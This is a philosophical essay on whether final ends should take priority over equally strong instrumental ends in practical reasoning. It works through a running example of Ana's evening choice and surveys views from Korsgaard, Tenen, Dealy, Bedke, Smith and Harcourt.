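# Priority of Final Ends over Instrumental Ends in Practical Reasoning

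## Final ends, instrumental ends and the question of priority

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. A person reasoning this way surveys the actions open to her and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, weighs the considerations for and against each. Much of what she weighs comes from her ends, the things she wants. Her final ends are the things she wants for their own sake, and her instrumental ends are the things she wants only because they help bring about something else. For example, she may want to hear a song for its own sake but want a ticket only because it gets her into the concert.

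Sometimes a person has to choose between an option that serves a final end and one that serves only an instrumental end. An instrumental end can matter a great deal, so the question of priority is what a rational agent should do when the two ends matter equally. One argument for putting the final end first is that nobody would care about the instrumental end without some final end behind it.

### Kinds of end

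The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists pleasure, the welfare of one's children, the success of a favourite team and the end of injustice among the things that people plausibly want for their own sake. Coins for a parking meter and an appointment with the dentist are instrumental ends for nearly everybody. Many other ends are mixed, meaning that the agent wants them both for their own sake and for what they lead to. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Mixed ends are not instrumental ends, because an instrumental end is by definition wanted only for what it leads to. Some cases are harder to classify, such as holding one's tongue when this is a way of being civil rather than a means to civility.

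Philosophers often write "intrinsic" where this report uses "final", but the two words can mean different things. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (2012) argues for keeping the distinction between ends and means separate from the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call a thing's value intrinsic if it depends on the thing's internal properties, and final if the thing is valuable for its own sake. Someone may treasure a ring for its own sake because a grandmother wore it, which is not an internal property of the ring. "Final" is the safer word here because the question of priority concerns what an agent wants for its own sake, whatever the source of its value.

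"Priority" can mean priority in explanation or priority in choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the first with a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the chain reaches something that just is good, and its goodness explains the goodness of everything earlier in the chain. In this sense intrinsic value has "a certain priority" over extrinsic value. This does not settle priority in choice, because two people can agree completely about which goods explain which and still disagree about what to do when a means and an end weigh the same.

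### Ana's choice and the priority thesis

Ana has one free evening and two options. One is to stay in and play music, which she wants to do for its own sake. The strength of an end is how much it counts in a choice, on a scale shared by the ends she is comparing. Music has strength 10 for her, and if she stays in, she is certain to get what she wants.

Or she can work a paid shift. She does not enjoy the work and wants the money only to visit her sister. The visit is a final end of strength 20. It might happen without the extra money and might not happen with it, but the shift raises its chance by 0.5, so the shift's strength is also 10 (0.5 × 20). This arithmetic is familiar from theories of motivation. Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* treats each force for or against an action as the product of a desire's strength and a belief about how acting will affect the chance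 of satisfying it. Ana cannot do both, the music makes no difference to the visit, and nothing else counts for or against either option.

The priority thesis concerns cases like Ana's, in which an agent can take either of two options but not both. One option serves a final end, the other serves only an instrumental end, the two ends are equally strong, and nothing else separates the options. According to the thesis, a rational agent must prefer the option that serves the final end, so Ana, if she is rational, must prefer the music.

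An option that "serves only an instrumental end" still serves a final end indirectly. Ana's shift serves the visit, but it serves only an instrumental end in the sense that everything she wants for its own sake from the shift comes through the money. Both options in every such choice therefore serve final ends, one directly and the other through a means.

The word "must" also matters, because someone who rejects the thesis can still allow Ana to play music. If the options tie, she may break the tie either way. But the opponent denies that she would make a mistake by being indifferent or by going to work. So the mere fact that many people in her place would stay at home and play is weak evidence for the thesis.

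The thesis also differs from lexical priority, a ranking in which any amount of one kind of end outweighs every amount of another. If Ana wanted the visit a little more, at strength 22, the shift would have strength 11 and the thesis would no longer apply. Under lexical priority for final ends served directly, she would still have to choose the music, even if the shift had strength 1,000.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, the usual account defines a desire's strength by its control of action. One desire is stronger than another if the agent would tend to act on it when all else is equal and she believes that she could satisfy either desire but not both. Decision theorists similarly derive strengths of preference from a large set of pairwise preferences. If strength were nothing more than this, two ends would be equally strong when the agent had no tendency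 to choose one over the other, and the priority thesis would amount to the odd claim that no rational agent ever has a final and an instrumental end of equal strength. Defending the thesis in its natural sense therefore requires a measure of strength that does not already include the verdict on the choice at hand. Ana's numbers are such a measure because they come from how much she wants the music and the visit, and from what she believes about the shift, before she compares the two evenings.

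### Three readings of "equal strength"

People who disagree about cases like Ana's may have different equalities in mind, and the right answer may change from one to another.

On one reading, Ana feels her desires for the music and the shift equally strongly. But how strongly she feels a desire is a poor measure of how much she wants something. Burdman argues in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* that desires can be strong or weak along several dimensions, including how intensely the agent feels them, how highly she values their objects and how far they move her to act, and that none of these is the true one. A desire can be stronger than another on one dimension and weaker on a different one. For example, a psychiatrist may feel a strong attraction to a patient while her desire to act rightly and keep her career is, on any sensible view, stronger. Burdman also cites an experiment by Juliano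 and Brandon in which smokers reported more craving when the experimenters had led them to expect a cigarette soon. The expectation made the desire feel more pressing, but it is doubtful that the smokers wanted the cigarette any more than before.

Burdman restricts these claims to things people want for their own sake, but a means can just as easily feel more or less urgent than it should. The derived strength of an instrumental end is the strength it should have, given the final ends it serves and how far it raises their chances. Suppose the shift attracts Ana exactly as much as the music does, perhaps because her employer pays in cash at the end of the night. If she believes, on reflection, that the money would raise the chance of the visit by only 0.3, the shift's derived strength is 6, and she should choose the music because 10 is more than 6. If she believes the rise would be 0.7, the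 derived strength is 14 and she should go to work, although the shift attracts her no more than before. Equal felt strength therefore supports no general rule by itself. It could support a rule of thumb if people regularly felt the pull of means too strongly, but experiments would have to test whether they do.

If we read the case as one of equal derived strength, this source of error is gone. The shift has strength 10 because the visit, at its increased probability, contributes that much, so there is no feeling about either option left to correct. If Ana must still prefer the music, then the kind of end has to count for something in addition to its strength. The priority thesis is most contentious in cases of this kind, which include Ana's as set up above.

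The remaining reading is older and involves no numbers. In the *Topics*, Aristotle explains how to argue about which of two things is more desirable. He limits the inquiry to things that are close together, since nobody needs help to see that happiness is more desirable than wealth. When "we do not see any advantage on either side", a single advantage is enough to decide. Among the advantages he lists is that people desire one thing for itself and the other for something else, as with health and gymnastics. On this reading, two goods are equal if they seem to rank equally before anyone looks for advantages, and a new consideration may upset that equality. Equal derived strength, by contrast, is the result of a completed calculation. A person could therefore accept Aristotle's rule for goods of roughly equal rank and still think that Ana, who has already done her calculation, has no remaining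 ground for preferring the music.

### Reasons and coherence

The thesis is about what a rational agent must prefer, and philosophers now usually distinguish two meanings of "rational". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates what an agent has reason to do from what would make her attitudes and actions cohere with one another. If a woman wants a gin and tonic more than anything and mistakes the petrol in a bottle for gin, mixing it with tonic fits her desire and her belief. On a theory that ties reasons to the actual facts, she has no reason to do it. Similarly, a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and knows which button would do it, is coherent if he intends to press the button. On a theory that ties reasons to what is of value, whatever the agent happens to want, he presumably has no reason to press it.

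Attitudes are incoherent when they clash in combination. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) is a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, yet does not intend to get on the bike. An observer can see that something is wrong without knowing what food she has at home or when the shops are open. An assessment of her coherence can differ from an assessment of her reasons even when she has made no mistake about the facts. If her reasons permit the shopping trip without requiring it, her intention to shop, her belief about the bike and her lack of an intention to ride may each be fine on their own, but the three still clash.

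The priority thesis can be a claim about reasons or a claim about coherence. The first claim is that when a final end and an instrumental end give an agent equally strong reasons, she ought to take the option that serves the final end. The second is that if an agent regards a final end and an instrumental end as equally strong, and knows that the latter is merely instrumental, her attitudes conflict unless she prefers the option that serves the final end.

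Suppose that Ana's sister has just moved abroad without Ana knowing, and one evening's wage could not make the visit more likely. Ana's attitudes haven't changed, so from her perspective the shift still has strength 10, and the coherence claim still applies to her. But if reasons depend on the facts, she now has no reason to work the shift. She still has a reason of strength 10 for the other option, so there is no tie for the claim about reasons to break.

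A defender of the thesis must also argue differently depending on whether the priority is meant to concern reasons or coherence. *Ends to Means* (Bedke 2017) treats ends as whatever an agent has underived reason to do or bring about. Some of that reason passes to the means, which philosophers call transmission, and the amount depends on how much the means raises the probability of the end compared with the worst the agent could do. If there is equal reason for the music and the shift by this measure, the defender has to explain why the transmitted reason should yield. *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt 2004) presents instrumental rationality as coherence among an agent's non-instrumental desires and her means-end beliefs. Ana wants the music at 10 and the visit at 20, and she believes that the shift adds 0.5 to the chance of the visit. Someone who thinks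 she is incoherent if she is indifferent between the music and the shift must show which of these attitudes conflict or propose a further requirement that she violates.

### The steps of the choice

An agent in Ana's position can take the decision in stages, and the priority thesis bears on only one of them.

1. She sorts her ends. The music and the visit are final, and the money is instrumental. If she noticed that she also liked the company at work for its own sake, the shift would serve a further final end directly and she would face a different choice.
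2. She works out how strong each end is. The strengths of the final ends are her starting point, while the strength of the money depends on the visit and on the difference that the shift makes to it. Where the pull of the money departs from that figure, she has to decide which of the two to go by.
3. She compares the options and counts each final end once. The 10 for the money is the visit's contribution, so she must not add it to another 10 for the visit and arrive at 20. Maguire and Snedegar, in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, make the corresponding point about reasons, that derivative ones contribute no separate weight.
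4. Finding 10 on each side, she decides whether the kind of end matters as well as its strength. If the priority thesis is true she must prefer the music, and if strength is all that counts she may do either.
5. She checks that the means still serves its purpose. Should her sister ring to say that she has already paid for Ana's ticket, the money no longer makes the visit any likelier, and the shift loses its strength of 10 even if Ana has grown used to thinking of it as worth an evening.

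## Telling final ends from instrumental ones

Ana's ends were easy to sort because the example stated her reasons for wanting them. Real people often do not know whether they want something for its own sake. A lawyer may be unsure, after twenty years, whether she wants the work itself or only the salary and respect that come with it, and she cannot use the priority thesis for guidance until she knows.

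### Three tests

Ana could try three tests on anything she wants. In the no-consequences test, she asks whether she would still want it if it led to nothing further. In the substitution test, she asks whether something else would do as well. In the broken-link test, she asks whether she would stop wanting it if she learned it had no connection to what she hoped to get from it. All three correctly classify her wage as an instrumental end. She would not want it if it led to nothing, the same sum from any other source would do, and she would lose interest in it if she learned that her sister had moved abroad. But each test gives the wrong answer in other cases.

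The no-consequences test resembles a thought experiment by G. E. Moore. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value, Moore advised readers to ask which things they would judge good if those things existed in complete isolation. The test can mislead because people may want a thing for its own sake only on condition that it is useful. Korsgaard gives the example of a mink coat. People who long for one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they do not want it merely as a means to warmth. But nobody would care about coats at all if human beings did not feel the cold. *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen 2022) discusses a cyclist who wants a bike for winning races and also admires the sleek design that makes it fast. If the bike became useless for racing, the cyclist might stop admiring it, and someone applying the test would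 wrongly conclude that the cyclist had wanted it only for winning.

The same test can also make a want look final when it is not. *On Giving Yourself a Sign* (Dealy 2024) describes Tom, who has texted Judy to ask whether she likes him. He badly wants her to reply "yes", although the reply would not make her like him. He would want it even if it led to nothing, because it would show that she already does. But he doesn't want the reply for its own sake.

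The substitution test assumes that tools are replaceable and treasured things are not. Tenen finds exceptions to both claims. People want pleasure for its own sake, yet many would accept another pleasure exactly like it without feeling any loss. In the opposite case, Candace loses a ring that her partner's grandmother had given to her partner. Candace cares about it only because holding it gives her partner joy. No other ring would do, but she does not want this one for its own sake. Similarly, if only one employer in town offered evening work, Ana's shift would be irreplaceable but still only a means.

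The broken-link test works well for simple cases. Dealy mentions Joe, a health enthusiast who loses his desire to exercise as soon as he stops believing that exercise causes good health. But a woman might treasure a watch because it was her grandfather's, then learn that a jeweller mixed up two watches years ago and hers belonged to a stranger. She may stop caring about it, although she never wanted it as a means to anything. Restricting the test to beliefs about what a thing brings about would solve the problem with the watch but not the one with the cyclist's bike. The test can also fail when a desire outlasts its link, as when someone keeps saving out of habit.

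Feelings don't reliably distinguish final ends from instrumental ones either. According to Tenen, the philosopher Gerald Gaus holds that we value something for its own sake if and only if we are disposed to feel a positive emotion towards it. Tenen replies that people also have feelings about mere tools. If a car breaks down just after a repair, its owner may scowl at it and slam the hood even if the family has another car. Grief is also an unreliable guide. People don't grieve for mere tools, but they don't grieve when a pleasure ends either, even though they want pleasures for their own sake.

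Tenen concludes that we should look at why people respond to a thing as they do, because they may protect, seek out or share things they value for their own sake and things they value for the sake of something else. Someone values a thing for the sake of something else if she is disposed to want it to contribute to that other thing, and to treat this desire as a reason for responding to it. Both conditions are necessary. A window-shopper may love the idea of wearing an expensive dress but not see this as any reason to buy it, so she does not value the dress for the sake of wearing it. A student who thinks he ought to study in the library but doesn't want to does not value the library for the sake of his exam. Candace meets both conditions, since she wants the ring to give her partner joy and searches for it for that reason.

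This is the most defensible of the proposals, and it fits the definitions of final and instrumental ends, which also depend on why the agent wants something. It is less convenient than a test because people can be wrong about their own reasons. The three tests still provide evidence about those reasons. If the lawyer finds that she would happily do the same work unpaid and unnoticed, she has evidence that she wants it for its own sake, though a different answer would not have settled the question.

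### Splitting a mixed end

The lawyer may also find that she wants the work for both kinds of reason. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon divides goods into three classes. People welcome harmless pleasures only for their own sake. They welcome understanding, sight and health both for their own sake and for their results. Exercise, medical treatment and ways of making money are burdensome, and people choose them only for their results. Socrates puts justice among the goods that people should welcome for both reasons, but Glaucon replies that most people would put it among the burdensome ones. He then proposes something close to a no-consequences test, comparing a just man whom everyone thinks unjust with an unjust man whom everyone thinks just.

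Socrates says the finest goods are those that people welcome both for their own sake and for their consequences. We should expect this ranking if the two grounds for wanting something add up, but it doesn't support the priority thesis, because it places these goods above those that people welcome for their own sake alone.

The strength of a mixed end is the sum of its own strength and its derived strength. Suppose Ana enjoys the company at work after all, and this enjoyment has strength 2. The money still contributes 10 by way of the visit, so the shift now totals 12 against 10 for the music. Since the two are no longer tied, the priority thesis doesn't apply, and she should go to work.

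Ana can work out the two parts in two ways. She can imagine that her sister has already paid for the ticket and ask herself how much she would still want to work the shift. If the answer is 2, the other 10 must have come from the visit. Or she can subtract the derived strength of 10, which she has already calculated, from 12.

These methods disagree when an end's own strength depends on its usefulness, as with the mink coat. Suppose Ana enjoys the shift only because it feels like doing something for her sister. Once the ticket is paid for, she no longer enjoys it. The first method then gives the shift an own strength of 0 and a derived strength of 12, which is more than the visit can account for. The second method correctly gives 2 for the enjoyment and 10 for the visit.

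A mixed end can also be part of a tie. If the visit had strength 16, the shift would get 8 from the visit and 2 from the company, again totalling 10. The priority thesis does not apply here because the shift no longer serves *only* an instrumental end. This is awkward for its defenders, because even a trace of enjoyment would release Ana from any requirement to choose the music. If she enjoyed the company at a strength of just 0.01, and the visit had strength 19.98, the total would still be 10 and the thesis would not apply. A natural extension of the thesis would compare how much of each total comes from final ends served directly. It would favour the music, with 10 out of 10, over the shift, with 0.01 out of 10. But the extended thesis would be harder to defend because it would apply to many more choices than the original.

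### Final value and intrinsic value

We cannot identify final ends by checking which things have value in themselves. Korsgaard's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing's value lies in the thing itself or comes from another source. Whether we value the thing as an end or as a means is a separate question. The mink coat is extrinsically good, since its value depends on the climate, the economy and what such coats symbolise, but people want it partly for its own sake.

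Korsgaard warns that treating the two distinctions as one leads to the view that anything good only because it is pleasant is a mere means to pleasure. Ana would probably not want to play music if she got no pleasure from it. If that made the music a means to pleasure, her evening would be a choice between two means, and the priority thesis would not apply. On Korsgaard's view, pleasure can instead be a condition of the music's being worth wanting, while Ana wants the music for its own sake.

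Korsgaard's argument that final goods can be extrinsically good relies on the idea that people's interests or choices can be the source of a thing's value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object in *A Distinction in Value* that "source" is ambiguous between the features for which we value something and whatever makes those features count. A chess move, for example, is legal because of what it is and how the pieces stand, but those features make it legal only because of human conventions. Similarly, our preferences might give an object its value, but if we prefer it entirely for its internal features, that value would be intrinsic in their sense.

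Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen still accept Korsgaard's conclusion, but they argue for it from cases in which the features that make something valuable are relational. A dress may be valuable because Princess Diana owned it, and a wilderness because no human being has touched it. One objection is that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. They answer that an admirer does not simply find the dress useful, and that we would still value the wilderness if we could never visit it. Another objection is that the value belongs to the fact that Diana's dress exists, and that her having owned it is an internal feature of that fact. They reply that this gets the order of explanation wrong. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness itself is valuable.

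Shelly Kagan argues in *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998) that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its instrumental value. He suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation might be valuable for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* rejects all such examples. It argues that if the pen has final value, it has it because it was instrumentally valuable, and it was instrumentally valuable because the result of the signing was valuable. The pen's final value would then come from the value of something else. Tucker thinks final value cannot come from there, and that such objects have sentimental value instead.

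This argument's weak point is its assumption that whatever is valuable for its own sake has its value independently of other valuable things. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, distinguishes basic final value, which a thing has regardless of its connection to other valuable things, from non-basic final value, which it has because of such a connection. A blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), similarly separates whether we value a memento for its own sake from whether it is of ultimate concern. Given these distinctions, the pen can have final value that depends on emancipation.

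The dispute affects the two versions of the priority thesis differently. If the thesis is about coherence, it concerns how the agent wants things, so an admirer who treasures Diana's dress for its own sake has a final end whether or not Tucker is right about the dress. If the thesis is about reasons, and reasons depend on value, Tucker's argument would mean that the admirer's reason to preserve the dress is not the kind the thesis favours.

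*Can instrumental value be intrinsic?* (Dorsey, 2012) challenges the link between final and intrinsic value from the other direction, analysing instrumental value as a disposition and concluding that it can sometimes be intrinsic. A glass is fragile because of its internal structure, even if nobody ever drops it. If a knife's usefulness is a disposition of the same sort, the knife may have it because of its sharp edge, even while it lies in a drawer. Intrinsic value would then not distinguish ends from means, and some final ends may lack it. So a defender of the priority thesis gains little by saying that an end deserves preference because its value lies in itself.

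### Derivative ends that are not means

A want can derive from another want even if its object is not a means. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a scarf from a friend. Its owner rarely wears it and has warmer ones, but values it as a token of the friendship. The owner values the scarf only because of the friendship, but not as a means, since keeping it doesn't bring the friendship about. Similarly, someone may value appreciating art because she values art and thinks appreciation is the fitting response to it.

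The scarf is not an instrumental end, so the priority thesis never counts against it. Whether the thesis counts in its favour depends on what "for its own sake" means. In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker considers three things philosophers might mean by final value. The scarf has final value if the term means value that is not instrumental, but not if it means ultimate value, which does not depend on the value of anything else. If the term means value as a goal, Tucker argues that no object can have it, because we can only aim at a state of affairs. The owner's goal would have to be something like keeping the scarf safe.

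Suppose Ana has a third option for the evening, mending a scarf that her sister knitted for her, which she wants to do at strength 10 because of what the scarf means to her. Whether a defender of the priority thesis should treat this like the music or like the shift depends on why means rank below ends. If they rank lower because nobody would care about them without some other end, the scarf should rank lower too, since Ana would not care about it without her sister. If they rank lower because they are merely ways of getting something else, the scarf should count as final, and Ana should prefer mending it to working the shift. A defender who uses both explanations therefore gives the scarf two different rankings.

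Acts that constitute an end are easier to classify. In another of Sylvan's examples, someone who intends to respect a housemate's privacy decides to knock and wait for an answer. On that occasion, respecting the housemate's privacy consists in knocking and waiting. Some philosophers would call this a "constitutive means", but Sylvan argues that the term misdescribes the person's reasoning. Similarly, a diner who wants something light and vegetarian may settle on the only salad on the menu and want to eat it for its own sake. She has made her end more specific without looking for a way to cause it.

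Such acts should count as final ends under the priority thesis, since otherwise almost nothing would. Ana can't play music without playing some particular piece. If playing that piece were merely a means to playing music, even her favourite way of spending the evening would be only an instrumental end.

Ingredients and preparations can be instrumental ends. Tenen mentions valuing a cup of sugar for the sake of a cake. The sugar becomes part of the cake, but fetching it still helps to make the cake, so the sugar is an instrumental end. Sylvan would not call going to the park a means of flying a kite, because it only puts a person in a position to do so. On the broader definition used here, going to the park is also an instrumental end for someone who wants to go only because it helps to get the kite into the air.

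The difference between constituting an end and causing it can be slight, yet the priority thesis depends heavily on it. Suppose Ana wants to be close to her sister for its own sake. She could spend the evening on the phone with her, or work a shift to pay for a visit. If a long call is part of being close, it serves the final end directly, and at equal strength the thesis requires her to make the call. If the call only helps to keep them close, it is a means like the shift, and the thesis requires nothing. It seems odd that the requirement should depend on which description is right when the call and the shift are equally good for her sister. A defender could reply that being close to someone really does differ from preparing to be close, even if some cases are borderline.

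Tom's desire that the reply say "yes" belongs to another class. Dealy calls a desire signatory if it derives from a desire for something else and the belief that its object would be a sign, but not a cause, of that other thing. Dealy argues that Tom doesn't just want to know how Judy feels. If hackers had encrypted his messages beyond recovery, Tom could never read the reply, but he would still hope that it said "yes". Likewise, a dying man who has given up hope of learning whether Atlantis existed may still hope that there are Atlantean artefacts on the sea floor.

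In unusual cases, people can act on a desire for something as a sign of something else they want. In Dealy's example, Donny wants to bowl a strike tonight because he believes that an extremely reliable predictor mailed him a million dollars if and only if she predicted that he would bowl one tonight. A strike would not cause the money to arrive, but he thinks it would be a sign that the money was coming. Dealy argues that Donny has a reason to bowl, in the belief-dependent sense of "reason", because he wants a strike and believes bowling is a means to one. But Dealy also argues that reasons of this sort are inferior and can be trumped by reasons grounded in intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake.

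This ranking draws the line in a different place from the priority thesis, so it isn't a precedent for it. Ana's reason to work, like her reason to play music, rests on an intrinsic desire, which in the case of work is her desire for the visit. Donny's bowling does nothing to bring about anything he wants for its own sake.

Signs also raise a problem about strength. Suppose the money has strength 20 for Donny, and a strike would add 0.5 to his confidence that it was on its way. If evidence counts towards strength, the strike has strength 10. If only causes count, it has strength 0, because the strike doesn't affect whether the money is in the post. On the causal measure, a sign can never be as strong as a final end, so the priority thesis never applies. On the evidential measure, the two can tie, but the thesis would need an extra clause to cover signs, since they are not instrumental ends.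 Preferring the final end would be easier to defend there than in Ana's case, because the strike doesn't help bring about the money, unlike the shift, which helps bring about the visit.

### Dewey's continuum

The American pragmatist John Dewey doubted that any fixed division between ends and means is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value, pragmatists hold that the world is always changing, the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, and an end in one context is a means in another. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for a timeless list of things to pursue for their own sakes. For example, Ana would play music tonight for its own sake, but next month she may play to prepare for an audition, and the job she wins there may pay for more visits to her sister.

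The distinction between final and instrumental ends concerns why someone wants a thing on a particular occasion, so drawing it doesn't require a timeless list of final ends. If Ana wants to play music tonight for its own sake, playing is a final end in tonight's choice, even if it becomes only a means next month. Something she first wanted as a means can also become a final end over time, as her reasons for wanting it change.

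Dewey's point is stronger as a claim about how often the priority thesis applies. If most things people want are partly ends and partly means, choices between a purely instrumental end and an equally strong final end will be rare. The thesis could still be true of those choices, but it would give people little help unless its defenders extended it to mixed ends.

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley took the objection further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He argued partly that we could never know that a thing had intrinsic value, so such value could play no role in our reasoning. The encyclopedia entry responds that things may have intrinsic value even if we don't know whether they do. An easier answer is that Ana can know she wants the music for its own sake without knowing whether it has intrinsic value.

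Tenen allows for chains of wants that never reach a final end, although having them may be irrational, and tentatively allows for loops. For example, a farmer might want to stay healthy only in order to tend the fields, and want to tend the fields only in order to stay healthy. If health raises the chance of tending the fields by 0.8, the want for health has 0.8 times the derived strength of the want to tend the fields. If tending the fields raises the chance of staying healthy by 0.5, the want to tend them has 0.5 times the derived strength of the want for health. The derived strength of the want for health must then equal 0.4 times itself (0.8 × 0.5), so both strengths must be 0. The farmer may feel both wants keenly, but neither has any derived strength to weigh against a final end.

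## Working out the strength of an instrumental end

Ana's shift gets its derived strength from a single final end, the visit to her sister, but many means affect several final ends. In general, the derived strength of a means is the sum, over the final ends it serves, of each end's strength multiplied by the rise in its probability:

D = s₁(p₁ − b₁) + s₂(p₂ − b₂) + …

For each final end, s is its strength, p is its probability if the agent takes the means, and b is its probability if she does not. For Ana's shift, the sum has only one term. Working raises the chance of the visit from, say, 0.3 to 0.8, which gives the same 10 as before. Sinhababu also adds up the forces for and against each action, but he does so to explain what people do rather than to set a standard for it.

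### Several ends at once

Suppose the shift is at a friend's café, which Ana wants to stay open whether or not she gains from it. Keeping the café open is then another of her final ends, with strength 10, and her help tonight would raise the chance of achieving it by 0.1. The shift gets 10 from the visit and 1 from the café. Its total strength of 11 is greater than that of the music, so she should go to work.

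A means can also make a final end less likely to be achieved, which counts against the means. Suppose there is no friend's café, but Ana is singing in a choir tomorrow morning. She wants to sing well at strength 15, and a late night would lower her chance of doing so by 0.2. This reduces the shift's derived strength by 3, to 7, so she should play music. If the late night lowered her chance of singing well by 0.8, the reduction would be 12 and the shift's derived strength would be −2. She should then avoid the shift even if she had nothing else to do.

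Adding the contributions assumes that the ends don't interfere with each other. A food that is both tasty and healthy may well be worth the sum of the two, but two pleasant tastes can be unpleasant together. Ends can also compete for the same means. If Ana's wage would pay for either the visit or a new guitar, she can't count the shift as fully raising the chance of both. To work out how much it raises the chance of each, she first has to decide how she would spend the money, or estimate how likely she is to spend it each way.

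The formula also assumes that Ana is neutral about risk. It gives every rise of 0.5 in probability the same weight, whether the visit goes from impossible to an even chance or from an even chance to certain. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that allows a rational agent to weight probabilities differently. A cautious agent might, for example, square them. A rise from 0 to 0.5 would then count as 0.25, and the shift would have strength 5. A rise from 0.5 to 1 would count as 0.75, and the shift would have strength 15. So a cautious person might prefer an evening of music to a chance of a visit, regardless of which is an end and which is a means. Anyone who uses Ana's case to test the priority thesis has to assume that she is neutral about risk or adjust the numbers until the options tie again.

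### Does rationality require the multiplication?

The philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that reasoning about means has any standard of its own. His example, quoted in a 2007 blog post, is a teacher who shows weakness if he believes he ought to care how well he teaches but doesn't care. The teacher also shows weakness if he does care and believes that detailed comments on essays are essential to good teaching, but doesn't write any. Raz found it plausible that the teacher fails by the same standard in both cases.

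According to the post, Michael Smith replies that Raz overlooks people's distinctive capacity to "multiply out" the strength of an ultimate desire and their confidence that a means will work. This gives them a desire for the means with the right weight. It is hard to think of anything similar for final ends, since Ana, for example, did not reach 20 for the visit by multiplying.

An agent can have a distinctive capacity without being irrational for not using it. In his half of the symposium with Harcourt, Smith argues that his requirement of coherence does not apply to choices or intentions, because only some of our beliefs about means concern things we could do. Someone who wants a dry afternoon, and thinks a west wind would bring one, has a reason to hope for a west wind even though she can't do anything about it. Smith adds that an agent can meet the requirement locally or more globally.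 Ana would meet it only locally if she gave the shift exactly the weight that the visit supports but forgot what a late night would do to her singing.

Smith holds that it is incoherent to want an end, believe that something is a necessary means to it, and not want the means. Harcourt replies that this incoherence is an illusion, which depends on the false assumption that people who want something also want every property they know it has. Ana may want to visit her sister, knowing that any visit will include an argument about politics, without wanting the argument. Harcourt also thinks that wanting the end but not the means can be perfectly rational when the agent knows that he can't have what he wants. A man of seventy might wish he could be an Olympic sprinter without having any wish to train.

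The formula gives the sprinter's training a derived strength of 0, even if training is necessary, because it would not raise his chance of running in the Olympics. The point about properties is more serious. A defender of Smith who replies that a means, unlike a mere accompaniment, helps to bring the end about is restating the claim that wanting should pass from ends to means. A better defence is to consider someone who gives means no weight. If Ana wanted the visit with strength 20, believed that the shift would add 0.5 to its chance, and still saw nothing in favour of working, she would turn the shift down to spend an evening staring at the wall, which would be a mistake by her own standards.

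This defence works only for means that the agent could take. Harcourt would accept that limit, since he doubts that the norms of instrumental rationality apply to desires as such. But restricting the norms to possible actions seems too narrow. Suppose Sarah wants to avoid needless pain, and strangers tell her they are about to drag her to a dentist to have a healthy tooth pulled. She can't stop them, but if she didn't care at all whether they left her alone, her desires would still seem incoherent.

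The requirement also cannot cover every means to everything a person wants. Someone who would like shorter fingernails is not irrational for not wanting to trim them with a chainsaw. One way to limit the requirement is to apply it only to means that the agent has noticed as means. It would still apply to Ana, who has certainly noticed that the shift is a means to the visit. She could also satisfy it by ceasing to want the visit, because it rules out only the combination of wanting the visit and not wanting the shift.

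The multiplication formula may not be the only requirement on the strength of desires. On another proposal, someone who believes she ought to do something must want to do it more than any available alternative. If Ana accepts the priority thesis and concludes that she ought to play music, she must then want to play music more than she wants to work the shift, even though the formula gives both desires a strength of 10. The two requirements are compatible if the formula applies to her desires before she deliberates and the other requirement applies to her preference afterward.

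### Means that are not necessary

Ana could raise the fare in other ways, such as selling an old bicycle, so the shift is not a necessary means to the visit. Philosophers widely accept that a reason to do something is also a reason to take any necessary means to it, but they disagree about means that are not necessary.

On the liberal account in *Ends to Means* (Bedke 2017), any action that does more for an end than the worst alternative counts as a means to it, provided that the action *makes* the end more probable. Niko Kolodny describes a boxer who always makes a small movement before he throws a punch. A punch is more likely to land given the movement, but the movement does nothing to make it land, so it is not a means on this account.

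Kolodny prefers to ask how likely an action is to help bring about the end. In Bedke's counterexample, defenders have fired an interceptor that has a 0.5 chance of stopping a nuclear warhead. They can either fire a second interceptor, which would raise the chance of stopping the warhead to 0.75, or send an electromagnetic pulse, which would raise it to 0.7. The pulse has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives. The second interceptor will help only if the first one misses, so its chance of helping is 0.25, and Kolodny's test favors the pulse. But the defenders should obviously fire the second interceptor, because it gives them the best chance of survival.

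Bedke also argues against adding any further condition to probability-raising. If Alice has two ends, each of strength 10, an action that raises the chance of each by 0.5 scores 10. Another action, which raises the chance of one end by 0.5 and of the other by 0.99, scores 14.9. But a philosopher might think that every true means must have some extra feature, which the second action lacks in relation to the end it raises by 0.99. Insisting on that feature would cut the second action's score to 5 and favor the first action, which does less for Alice's ends overall.

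Bedke's choice of baseline affects how Ana should calculate the value of each option. Suppose she could also gamble away her savings, which would cut the chance of the visit to 0.1. Relative to that baseline, working raises the chance by 0.7, which is worth 14. Staying in raises it by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3, which is worth 4, and the music adds 10, so the two options still tie at 14. If she compared the 14 for working with only the 10 for the music, she would wrongly conclude that working was better. She can use any baseline, as long as she uses the same one for every option and counts everything of value in each.

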